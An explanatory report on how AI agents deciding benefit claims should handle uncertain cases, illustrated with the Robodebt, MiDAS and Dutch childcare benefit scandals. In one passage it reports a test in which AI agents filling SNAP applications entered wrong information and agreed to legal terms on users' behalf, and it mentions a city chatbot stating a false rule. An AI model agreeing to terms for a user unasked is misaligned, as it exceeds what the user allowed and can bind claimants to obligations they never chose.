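# How AI agents in benefit eligibility work should handle uncertain cases

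## How benefit claims are decided and where doubt arises

In benefit eligibility work, public agencies decide whether a person who claims a benefit meets the program's conditions, and how much to pay. These benefits include unemployment pay, food aid, health coverage and help with childcare costs. Agencies now use artificial intelligence for tasks such as reading claimants' documents and flagging files that probably contain mistakes, and some are trying out AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads a case file, uses tools such as a database search, and proposes or takes the next step in a claim.

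Many claims are easy for an agent to handle, such as those where the payslips match the form and the income is well under the limit. Uncertain cases are harder because the evidence in the file or the wording of the rules does not settle the outcome. The agent still has to approve the claim, ask for more information, deny the claim, or refer it to an eligibility worker, an agency employee with authority to decide claims. The right choice depends a good deal on how the doubt arose and on what the agency is deciding at the time.

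The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely called food stamps, gives low-income households in the United States a monthly sum for groceries on a payment card. State agencies run it under federal rules. It serves roughly 36 million people, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and costs more than $100 billion a year, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

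### The course of a claim

The federal SNAP regulations in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) let a household file an application with only a name, an address and a signature. The state then has 30 days from the filing date to get benefits to an eligible household, or seven if the household is nearly out of money. One way to qualify for the faster service is to have a gross income under $150 a month and no more than $100 in cash and savings.

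An eligibility worker then interviews someone from the household, in person or by phone. Besides going through the form, the worker has to "explore and resolve with the household unclear and incomplete information". The US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, also lists helping the household gather its proof among the worker's tasks. So the interview is a good place to clear up doubt. But *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on automation in benefits agencies, notes that people commonly cite the interview as the largest barrier to taking part in SNAP, and that it is often available only during working hours.

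The agency then verifies what the household said through documents or a person outside the household. It must verify some facts for every new applicant, including gross income and identity, and others only if they look questionable. The household is mainly responsible for getting the documents, but the agency must help a household that cooperates, give it at least 10 days, and accept any reasonable evidence. If the documents aren't enough, the worker may phone an employer or a landlord.

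The agency also checks the household against government databases. Under the regulations, records of Social Security payments and unemployment benefits normally count as verified when the agency receives them, but a wage record is not proof by itself. Before using one to deny, cut or end a benefit, the agency normally has to check the amount, whether the household really had the money, and in which months.

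The agency then decides, often late. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 twenty states met the 30-day limit less than 80% of the time, and that Alaska met it 39% of the time. The agency must determine who caused a delay. An eligible household still gets its benefit for the month in which it applied if the agency was at fault, but loses that month's benefit if it caused the delay itself, for example by not sending proof after the agency had asked for it and offered help.

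Once payments begin, the household must report certain changes, such as a new job at different pay, and renew its claim at intervals of six months to two years or more, depending on the state. Renewal involves less checking than a first application. The agency verifies income again if the source is different or the amount has changed by more than $50. Otherwise, it must not verify income again unless the information is incomplete, inaccurate, inconsistent or outdated.

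Some claims end with the agency deciding that it paid too much and asking for the money back. A worker calculates the correct benefit for each month and subtracts it from what the household received. The difference is a federal debt, even if the agency made the mistake, and every adult who was in the household at the time is liable for it. The calculation must go back at least twelve months, and can go back up to six years, from when the agency became aware of the overpayment. If the household made an unintended error, the state can recover the money from later benefits, at a rate of 10 percent according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. USDA's *Collecting Food Stamp Recipient Claims From Federal Income Tax Refunds* (1995) also set up collection from tax refunds and federal salaries. Households have a shorter limit, and can generally recover no more than twelve months of benefits lost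 through an agency error.

### Five sources of doubt

The most common source of doubt is a missing document. Suppose a claimant earns $900 a month cleaning offices but has no payslip, because her employer pays by bank transfer and ignores her calls. Nothing in the file contradicts or confirms her figure. Gaps like this are probably a large part of why claims fail. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants are denied because they did not complete the process, rather than because they were ineligible. That figure presumably includes missed interviews as well as missing documents. The SNAP regulations distinguish between failing to cooperate and refusing to. An agency may deny a household that could take a required step and clearly will not. If there is any question whether the household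 is refusing or just failing to cooperate, the agency must offer help instead, though it can still close the application later if the proof never arrives.

Records can also conflict. Someone might report an income of $1,500 on a food aid form and $1,460 on a health coverage form in the same week because she rounded one figure. People can lose benefits they qualify for over small mismatches like this, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. A conflict is more serious when an outside record contradicts what the household reported. In SNAP, if that record is unverified, the agency must give the household a reasonable opportunity to resolve the discrepancy before it decides.

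Doubt can arise from the wording of a rule even when the facts are complete. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual* requires staff to ask a household about an unclear change if the information is less than 60 days old, "and" is of a kind the household must report, "or" significantly conflicts with what the household reported before. Suppose a four-month-old record significantly conflicts with the last application. Staff must ask about it if the 60-day limit applies only to the reporting condition, but not if the limit applies to the conflict condition too. An eligibility worker might resolve the ambiguity by checking the rest of the manual or the underlying federal rule. An agent that has retrieved only that one sentence will have to pick a reading, and may not recognize that there are two.

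A different kind of doubt arises where the law deliberately leaves a judgement to the official. Homeless people who pay for a few nights' shelter often have no receipts, and the SNAP regulations direct the caseworker to use "prudent judgment" about whether the proof they do have is adequate. If the claimed costs are in line with what homeless people typically pay, the worker may accept them without asking for more proof. The regulations leave this choice to a person, so reading them more closely will not produce an answer. Two careful workers could decide the same claim differently and both act lawfully. The office cleaner's claim may also depend on judgement, because when an employer will not cooperate and no other proof exists, the worker sets an income figure from the best available information.

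The last source of doubt is the agent itself. It can misread a payslip, for instance by taking the year-to-date total of $8,400 as the month's pay, which was $1,400. It can also state a rule that does not exist. Ho and colleagues cite New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, by Propel, a company that makes an app for people on benefits, describes a test of leading agent products on SNAP applications. The agents found the right website and began the application, and at their best they spotted discrepancies in it. They also entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf.

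An agent's mistake can look like one of the other kinds of doubt. An agent that skips the third page of an upload will report a missing document, and one that misreads a wage will report a conflict between records. These mistakes do not make the case itself uncertain, because a careful person reading the same file might see no difficulty.

### The same doubt in four decisions

Take one gap, two months of missing payslips, and move it through the life of a claim.

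On a new claim, the household has to supply the missing information, with the agency's help. It receives nothing while it waits unless it qualifies for the fast service, so a delay is a burden even if the agency eventually approves the claim.

At renewal, the agency may not be allowed to ask for missing payslips. If the claimant has the same employer and her pay has changed by $50 or less, the agency can ask for them only if it has some other reason to think her information is wrong or out of date. An agent that asked every household for a full set of documents would violate the regulations, and some people would presumably fail to provide them.

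Ending a benefit partway through an award is different because the agency is proposing the change. This is an adverse action, which means any decision to refuse, reduce, suspend or end a benefit, or to raise a debt. Suppose the payslips matter because a wage record has turned up. The agency has to verify that record, either with the employer or by writing to the household and asking for a reply within 10 days. The agency can check the facts if the household replies, but otherwise it sends a notice of adverse action. A household can therefore lose its benefit because the letter went to an old address, even if its income hasn't changed.

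The same gap is hardest to handle when the agency is raising a debt for past years. The two months may be five years back, and the employer may have closed. The household has already spent the money on food. The agency also needs a separate figure for each month, so evidence of someone's total earnings for a year does not show how much she was overpaid in March.

### What AI does in this work

Ho and colleagues sort state experiments with AI in benefits work into three waves: fraud detection, then chatbots, then help with deciding claims. By 2026 all three are in use at the same time, and the tools do roughly four jobs.

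Some AI tools read documents or help collect information. Kentucky uses text recognition on scanned proofs and loads them into its eligibility system, where a worker assigns them to a case. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Other tools answer the public's questions about how to apply or what has happened to a form. A third group flags files for closer review. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that Michigan has a tool that helps staff go through cases line by line before benefits are paid. Nevada has one that gives possible errors a risk score. States have a financial reason to want these flags because many will soon have to cover part of SNAP's cost if their payment error rate (the share of benefit money paid above or below the correct amount)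 is too high.

The remaining job is filling in forms, where the tools come closest to being agents. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* describes a prototype in Riverside County, California, for caseworkers who help families apply. The caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of an application. The agent searches the county's case system and other databases, works out what each field requires, enters what it finds, and lists the fields it could not complete. The caseworker reviews the form and can edit it before submitting it. Caseworkers who tried the tool reported that it saved them significant time.

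An agent of this kind differs from the software that agencies have used for longer. A fixed rules engine applies prewritten rules to facts entered in set fields. For example, it rejects a claim if income is above the limit. The same entries always produce the same answer. If a claimant uploads a note from her manager about reduced hours, the engine can't use it because it has no field for it. A risk score only estimates, usually from patterns in past files, how likely a file is to contain an error. It doesn't identify the error or the right benefit. An agent can read the manager's note, compare it with the payslip, look up the wage record and draft a letter to the employer. It can also get any of those steps wrong. Because its next step isn't fixed in advance, someone has to choose its default, meaning what it does with an uncertain case unless it learns more.

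Agencies let software act alone mostly when the facts are not in doubt. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists software that states use. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report without a worker if the household reports no change. If the report is incomplete or shows a change, the software creates a task for a worker. Georgia's software prepares certain renewals and marks mismatches, and a worker then decides. In Texas, a bot can start an adverse action. If death records perfectly match a one-person household, it updates the case and sends the notice. Most of these are rule-following bots, which states can introduce by notifying the federal office. To use AI, a state must first get approval and explain how it will limit bias and how it will audit individual actions if someone appeals.

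In SNAP, state civil servants still make the eligibility decision, though USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invites states to test using other staff while the agency reviews that requirement. Federal guidance on unemployment insurance is less consistent. Ho and colleagues point to a 2021 Labor Department letter that reserves eligibility decisions for civil servants and bars automated findings of fraud or overpayment. A 2012 handbook from the same department accepts automated decisions on a few limited issues if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Otherwise, a human adjudicator must intervene. This rule is sensible, but it works only if the software can detect when a second conclusion is possible, and Ho and colleagues think it would be very difficult to enforce.

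### Rosa's claim

Rosa is an invented claimant applying to an invented program. She has one child and claims $300 a month. The program's income limit is $2,000 a month, and Rosa reports earning $1,500. A wage database shows $2,400 a month from an employer she says she has left, but she has no letter proving she left.

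## Robodebt and MiDAS: debts raised from missing evidence

Missing evidence is hardest to replace when an agency is deciding whether someone was overpaid benefits in past years. Two governments have already automated that decision, and both treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof against them. Australia's program, now known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and raised debts against people who had not explained a gap between their tax records and their benefit records. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, started in 2013, raised debts and also accused people of fraud.

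### How Robodebt raised a debt

Australia pays its main working-age benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service then run by the Department of Human Services. Employers reported each worker's total wages for the year to the tax office, and could give the whole tax year as the dates of employment.

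According to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, by legal aid lawyers Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), Centrelink had compared the two sets of records since 2001. At first, a mismatch only started an investigation. Each year the department selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that Robodebt was meant to eliminate nearly all of this staff work (2023; overview chapter in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone.

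The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which the two sides in a later test case drew up, describes the 2017 version of the process, which started with the match. The department multiplied a person's total wages for the tax year by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit. If the result differed from the earnings the person had reported, the department sent a letter.

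The letter told the person to check the tax office's information, usually online. It went to the last address on file, even if the person had left the benefit system years earlier. Staff left out a phone number for the division running the reviews so that people would have to use the website.

The online form showed the employer's name, the amount earned and the dates, and the person could confirm or correct them. But the department didn't warn people how it would use the amount, so someone might correctly confirm what she had earned over the year without realizing that the department would then spread it over fortnights in which she had earned nothing.

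If the person did not reply, or could not supply proof the department accepted, the department divided the employer's total evenly across the employment period. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had earned the average, and claimed the difference as a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

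The department then often added a penalty of 10%. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, about 72% of debts in the first online version included a penalty. The department collected the money by deducting it from current benefits or sending debt collectors after people who no longer received any. It could also take their tax refunds, largely automatically. When a refund fell due, the department's computers sent the tax office the amount of the debt, and the tax office handed over the refund, up to the amount of the debt.

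### The averaging error

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses the job, and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. Her employer has recorded her as employed for the whole year.

The department expects her to have reported half of her A$26,000 annual income because she spent half the year on benefit. She reported zero, so the first check already wrongly flags a discrepancy of A$13,000. Averaging then gives her A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights.

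This becomes a debt under the income test for Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment. In the first half of 2012, a single person without children could receive up to A$489.70 a fortnight. The first A$62 of earnings did not count. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 therefore reduced the payment by A$94 plus A$450, or A$544, more than the whole payment.

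| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit due on actual earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$489.70 | A$0 |

If that rate applied throughout, she was entitled to the full A$6,366 she received. The department would demand it all back plus a 10% penalty, for a total of about A$7,003.

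Averaging would have worked if the employer had entered the right dates. Spreading A$26,000 over 13 fortnights gives A$2,000 for each fortnight of work and nothing afterwards, so there would have been no debt. The method needs steady pay, so it also works for someone on the same wage all year. But most of the people the department applied it to did not have steady pay. According to Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 79% of the people caught up in Robodebt were on Newstart or one of two payments for students and young people, and people on these payments tend to have casual and unstable jobs.

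Deanna Amato, whose case ended the practice, worked for a café throughout the 2011–12 tax year. She went from full-time to casual hours when she began studying, and received a student benefit from April. The department averaged her income of A$24,811 for the year to A$949.05 a fortnight, roughly four times what she earned while on benefit. It demanded A$2,924.28 plus a penalty of A$291.10. The letters went to a house she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her A$1,709.87 tax refund.

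By the time the department reached Amato's file in 2018, it had put a compliance officer back into the process. The officer ran the averaged calculation at 8.21 one morning and phoned Amato three minutes later, but she did not answer. She did not answer a second call the next day either, and within an hour the officer had decided that she owed the money. The department's instructions required the officer to check her file, but did not allow the officer to use the earnings she had reported at the time unless she verified them in conversation. Because they never spoke, the officer had little to use except the average.

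A year later a second officer reviewed the debt and noticed that the calculation included a fortnight before her payments began. The officer corrected that error but left the averaging in place. The new figure was A$2,504.42.

The department did not ask the café or Amato's bank for records until July 9, 2019, after she had sued. The café replied within a week and the bank within two. The records showed that she had received A$1.48 too much in one fortnight and A$486.64 too little across two others.

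### Why the debts were unlawful

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a past payment is a debt only if the person was not entitled to it, and entitlement to these benefits depended on the person's income in each fortnight. In November 2019, shortly before the hearing, the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court made orders both sides had agreed to.

A note to the orders, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, explains why no debt had arisen. The calculation assumed that Amato had earned her yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. The officer had "no probative material" to support that assumption, and Amato's own reports of uneven earnings were evidence against it. Because nothing in the file could support a debt, the conclusion that she owed one was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

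According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) on the case, the government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. The law allowed a penalty only if the person had knowingly or recklessly given false information, or had failed to provide legally required information. Failing to respond to a letter that never arrived did not meet either condition.

Because the parties agreed to the orders, no judge ruled after a full argument. But the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had reached much the same view in September, advising that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over matching periods. This leaves some room for averaging, for example where payslips show the same wage every fortnight. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*,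 Kyrou (2024), a judge, describes the lawful uses as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

Amato's lawyers also argued, in Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), that the program had reversed the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses if a fact cannot be established. The Act required an officer to have a rational basis for finding a debt, so the department should have lost if nobody could establish what Amato earned in May 2012, but under Robodebt she lost unless she could disprove the average. The department could legally compel employers and banks to hand over records. Recipients could not, and some of their old employers had closed or would not help. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about earnings up to five years old.

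A department lawyer defended the practice in 2017, advising that officials could act on averaged income as a last resort, once a person had been given the chance to provide better information and had not. The argument has some merit, since an agency cannot leave every review open forever and some of these people had been overpaid. But a failure to reply is very weak evidence of what someone earned, especially if the letter went to an old address. Averaging wasn't the last resort in Amato's case, because nobody had written to the café.

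### The warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income the same way as before.

The same warning then came up many times in appeals. People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it questions of law. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not address whether averaging was lawful.

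Kyrou counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and around 114 that accepted it, so about four in five went against the department's method. A minister gave a figure of 424 adverse decisions in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Some of these decisions came after the program had stopped, so they cannot all count as missed warnings.

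The department neither appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions are usually published, nor stopped averaging. It corrected the individual cases and kept averaging in the rest, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. First-level decisions were unpublished, so most recipients had no way of knowing about them. In May 2018 an internal recommendation was not to challenge one decision, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". That August the department received a law firm's draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but never had it finalized.

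Most people did not reach the tribunal. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review, and that many reviewing officers used averaging again.

### Findings, compensation and the count of people harmed

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had acted dishonestly to conceal the lack of a legal basis, and that by early 2017 the government had enough information to abandon the program or change it drastically. It also recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review.

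The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 that body found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of them, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 proposal. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the program. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

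In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement with A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from 2021. Under the terms set out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), people who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt debt contributed materially to the death. Services Australia expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

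Published figures for the number of people affected range from 381,000 to more than a million, mostly because they count different things. The largest is a count of reviews. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the first online version, 681,292 under the second and 247,459 under the third, about 1.15 million in all. This fits the estimate in *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) that letters went to more than a million people. Many of the reviews did not end in an averaged debt.

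Beach reports that approximately 433,000 people had unlawful averaged debts, totalling at least A$1.763 billion. The government recovered about A$751 million of that from roughly 381,000 people, leaving about 52,000 who had paid nothing. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower, with A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion written off. The A$1.751 billion is so close to Beach's total for all the debts that it probably includes the refunded money, so adding the Commission's two figures would count some debts twice.

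The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims without defining "victim". That figure may include people who received a letter, sent in payslips and had a debt calculated from those payslips. The settlement pays this group nothing, because their debts were not based on averaging.

### MiDAS: from an unanswered question to a fraud finding

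Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment claims in October 2013. Its treatment of suspected fraud did the most damage. A federal appeals court described how MiDAS handled these cases in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people the agency had accused of fraud. The case was at an early stage, so the court took their allegations as true.

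MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Michigan employers report wages by the quarter, while claimants report them by the week. According to the lawsuit, the software spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, which is the same error Robodebt made, but over a shorter period. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so her truthful reports of no income look false.

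The agency then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. It asked whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits, but did not explain what had made it suspicious. The software recorded a finding of fraud if the person did not reply within ten days, and it did the same for some replies.

This goes further than Robodebt did. Amounts and dates can establish an overpayment, but fraud also requires intent, and an unopened message is not evidence of intent. The penalties were also heavier, since Michigan could demand the benefits back plus up to four times their value, with interest, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. If the claimant above had received $300 a week for eight weeks, she would owe $2,400 in benefits and up to $9,600 in penalties.

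In 2015, the agency stopped letting software make fraud findings alone. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and rejected 20,965, or 93%. A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 fraud findings. The software had made about 40,000 of these without staff, which is probably the origin of the common statement that MiDAS accused some 40,000 people. The agency overturned 85% of the findings made without staff and 44% of those in which staff had played some part. The gap between the two rates does not measure how much staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases, but 44% is a very high error rate for fraud findings that a person had worked on. Overturning a fraud finding did not always mean that the original payment was right, since some people had presumably made honest mistakes.

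The agency settled one federal lawsuit in 2017. In another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit for suing started when the state took a person's money, not when it issued the fraud notice. This mattered because many people had never seen a notice. In 2022 the court held in the same case that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million.

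### Which failures carry over to an AI agent

Robodebt's central step was a division, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage records and questionnaire answers. Neither system was a language model. An AI agent could have handled Amato's file better by noticing that her reported earnings changed from one fortnight to the next, recognizing that a yearly total could not contradict them, and drafting the letter to the café. The department had stopped writing to employers largely to save staff time. An agent could draft such letters with little staff time, although employers would still have to answer them.

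But the agent would do this only if the agency's policy allowed it. The officers who handled Amato's debt could also see what she had reported, but were instructed not to rely on it. An agent with the same instructions would probably have raised the same debt. Choosing to treat silence as an answer by default does the same harm whether a formula, an officer or a language model applies the rule. So does sending a letter to an old address and counting the days without a reply. The risk of expanding too quickly also applies to agents. Robodebt went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot.

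An agent would also bring problems that these systems did not have. Every averaged debt contained the same flaw, so one test case discredited all of them, and the government could identify the people to refund by searching for that calculation. An agent might accept one claimant's explanation over the phone and reject a similar one the next day, and no single ruling would reveal which of its decisions were wrong. Robodebt's notices did not show how the department had reached the debt. An agent could easily set out the calculation, which would help some people find the mistake but could persuade others to pay if the agent confidently described an average as what they had earned.

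Rosa's file could go wrong in the same way, because she cannot prove that she left the employer listed in the wage database. Under Robodebt's rule, the agency would ask for a letter, wait, and then count the database's $2,400 a month as current income. It would then deny her claim because that is above the $2,000 limit. Under MiDAS's rule, the agency might also find that she had lied about leaving. Under either rule, the agency would decide without asking the employer when she last worked there.

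## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: suspicion treated as a finding

Robodebt and MiDAS did much of their damage because staff were no longer involved or could do little. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed suspicious files by hand, and thousands of parents still wrongly lost their childcare benefits. The discriminatory algorithm that people often blame for the scandal mainly determined whose files officials opened. The largest debts came from a strict reading of the law, which the highest court for benefit disputes upheld until 2019. Officials also put whole groups of parents under suspicion and barred many from repaying in instalments.

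### Paid in advance, settled later

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. Parents who work or study and use a registered provider get back part of the cost, from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority, which ran the scheme, paid the money in advance, before the family's income for the year was known, then calculated the final amount and reclaimed any excess.

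An honest parent could therefore end up in debt. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and a family expects to qualify for 96% of it, or €11,520. If one parent then finds a better job and the family qualifies for only 80%, or €9,600, they must repay €1,920. The bill is unpleasant, but it matches the overpayment, and the family has earned more in the meantime. In 2016 and 2017, four government advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that now pays these benefits, was still working to reduce repayment claims in 2026.

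### A small shortfall and the whole benefit

The debts became ruinous when the tax authority reclaimed far more than it had overpaid. The benefit covered part of the childcare bill, and parents had to pay the rest. If they paid their share late or only in part, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the authority could reclaim all the benefit they had received and stop future payments.

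Suppose two families each have a €12,000 bill and leave €120 of their own contribution unpaid. In both cases, the provider has received 99% of its money.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit paid in advance | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Own contribution due | €480 | €8,004 |
| Contribution left unpaid | €120 | €120 |
| Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | €115.20 | €39.96 |
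| Repayment under the strict reading | €11,520 | €3,996 |

The strict reading makes both debts 100 times larger. The poorer family owes nearly three times as much as the richer one because it had needed more help.

The law required parents to show what they had paid for childcare, but it did not explicitly say that an unpaid €120 cancelled the whole benefit. The tax authority concluded that a parent who could not account for the full cost was entitled to nothing. Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, sided with the authority for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that a parent who had paid part of the cost could keep a corresponding part of the benefit, and that the authority could consider hardship before reclaiming money. The court did not need new legislation to do this, so it could presumably have done it earlier.

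### The label that ruled out instalments

Officials who reviewed a file could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If that parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authority added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking whether it applied. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

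The size of a debt is not evidence that someone meant to cheat, and here the strict reading had inflated the debt. Both families in the table would owe more than €3,000 because of an unpaid €120. If the authority had reclaimed in proportion, neither would have owed close to that much. Spread over two years, the low-income family's €11,520 would come to €480 a month, which is already a lot on a low income. With the label, they had to repay the full sum at once.

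The authority could also take the money from a family's other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a November 2026 ruling by the district court in The Hague on one mother's case. The authority had reclaimed large sums from her in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017. It took part of the money from her new childcare benefit and from her benefits for rent, health insurance and raising children. The court found that the recoveries had snowballed until the family was in serious financial need, and held the state liable to her children as well. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling did not make the state liable to every affected child.

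### The risk model

In 2013 the tax authority began scoring applications and renewals with a risk classification model. Its developers compared correct and incorrect past applications. The model used several dozen risk factors and gave an application one or more points for each factor it met. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Payments to the parents who had filed those high-scoring applications stopped immediately, before an official had found anything wrong.

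The low-income family above had to find another €960 for childcare each month the benefit was suspended. A parent who could not do so might fall behind with the provider, and she would later lose the whole benefit because of the unpaid balance.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the model gave a foreign applicant a higher risk score than a Dutch one whose application was otherwise the same. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept given that difference in scores. Non-citizens must live in the country legally to qualify, but the authority could have settled that for each applicant by checking the residence record.

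The official who received the file did not learn why the score was high. The model also had a self-learning element, which could change how the model worked without a programmer's decision. If officials found more errors in certain files only because they looked harder at them, the model may have learned to send them more files like those.

Officials, not the model, decided whether someone had committed fraud and how much they owed. But an official who saw a high score without the reasons for it would probably keep looking until they found an error, and under the strict reading of the law, almost any error was enough to create a debt.

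### Whole groups under suspicion

Officials also selected parents without the model. They investigated childcare agencies they suspected of helping parents commit fraud. They stopped benefits for an agency's clients as a group and left each parent to prove entitlement. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation as disproportionately harsh.

Officials also chose groups by nationality. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. At least 97% of them were therefore investigated because of suspicions about other people. Officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

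Parents could do little to clear themselves. The authority asked them for more evidence but often refused to explain which information it thought was false or which document was missing. A parent might resend forty pages when the authority wanted one signature. The authority also had a financial reason to keep pursuing parents, since it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

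### How much the model explains

Without the model, the tax authority would still have investigated childcare agencies and nationalities, and a parent with €120 unpaid would still have had to repay the whole benefit. The harsh approach to fraud began in 2011, two years before the model. In its report on the model, Amnesty International calls it "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

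If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed in proportion, a flagged parent could still have lost several months of payments during the review, and foreign parents would have faced this more often than Dutch ones. That is a serious harm, and it is discrimination even if the parent gets every euro back. But the family in the example would have owed €115 instead of €11,520.

So the model led to unequal selection and sudden suspensions. Parliament created a system of advance payments and strict rules of proof, with little explicit protection for people who made small mistakes. The tax authority chose the harshest reading of those rules, and the Council of State let it stand until 2019. Officials ran the group investigations, said nothing about missing evidence and applied the default label. These causes also made one another worse. A suspension could lead to a missed payment, the strict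 reading turned that into a large debt, and the size of the debt then counted as a sign of bad intent.

### What the investigations found

Much of what the public knows about the model comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which reported in July 2020 on the tax authority's use of nationality. It found that citizenship was one of the model's inputs, that officials did not see the reasons for a score, and that the tax authority had searched its databases by nationality. It concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International drew on that work and called the practice racial profiling. It asked the government to ban nationality and ethnicity from risk scores used to look for suspects, and to stop using opaque systems to detect benefit fraud.

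Parliament's first inquiry covered more than the model. According to the Dutch cabinet's later summary, the inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law in how it ran the benefit. The government resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

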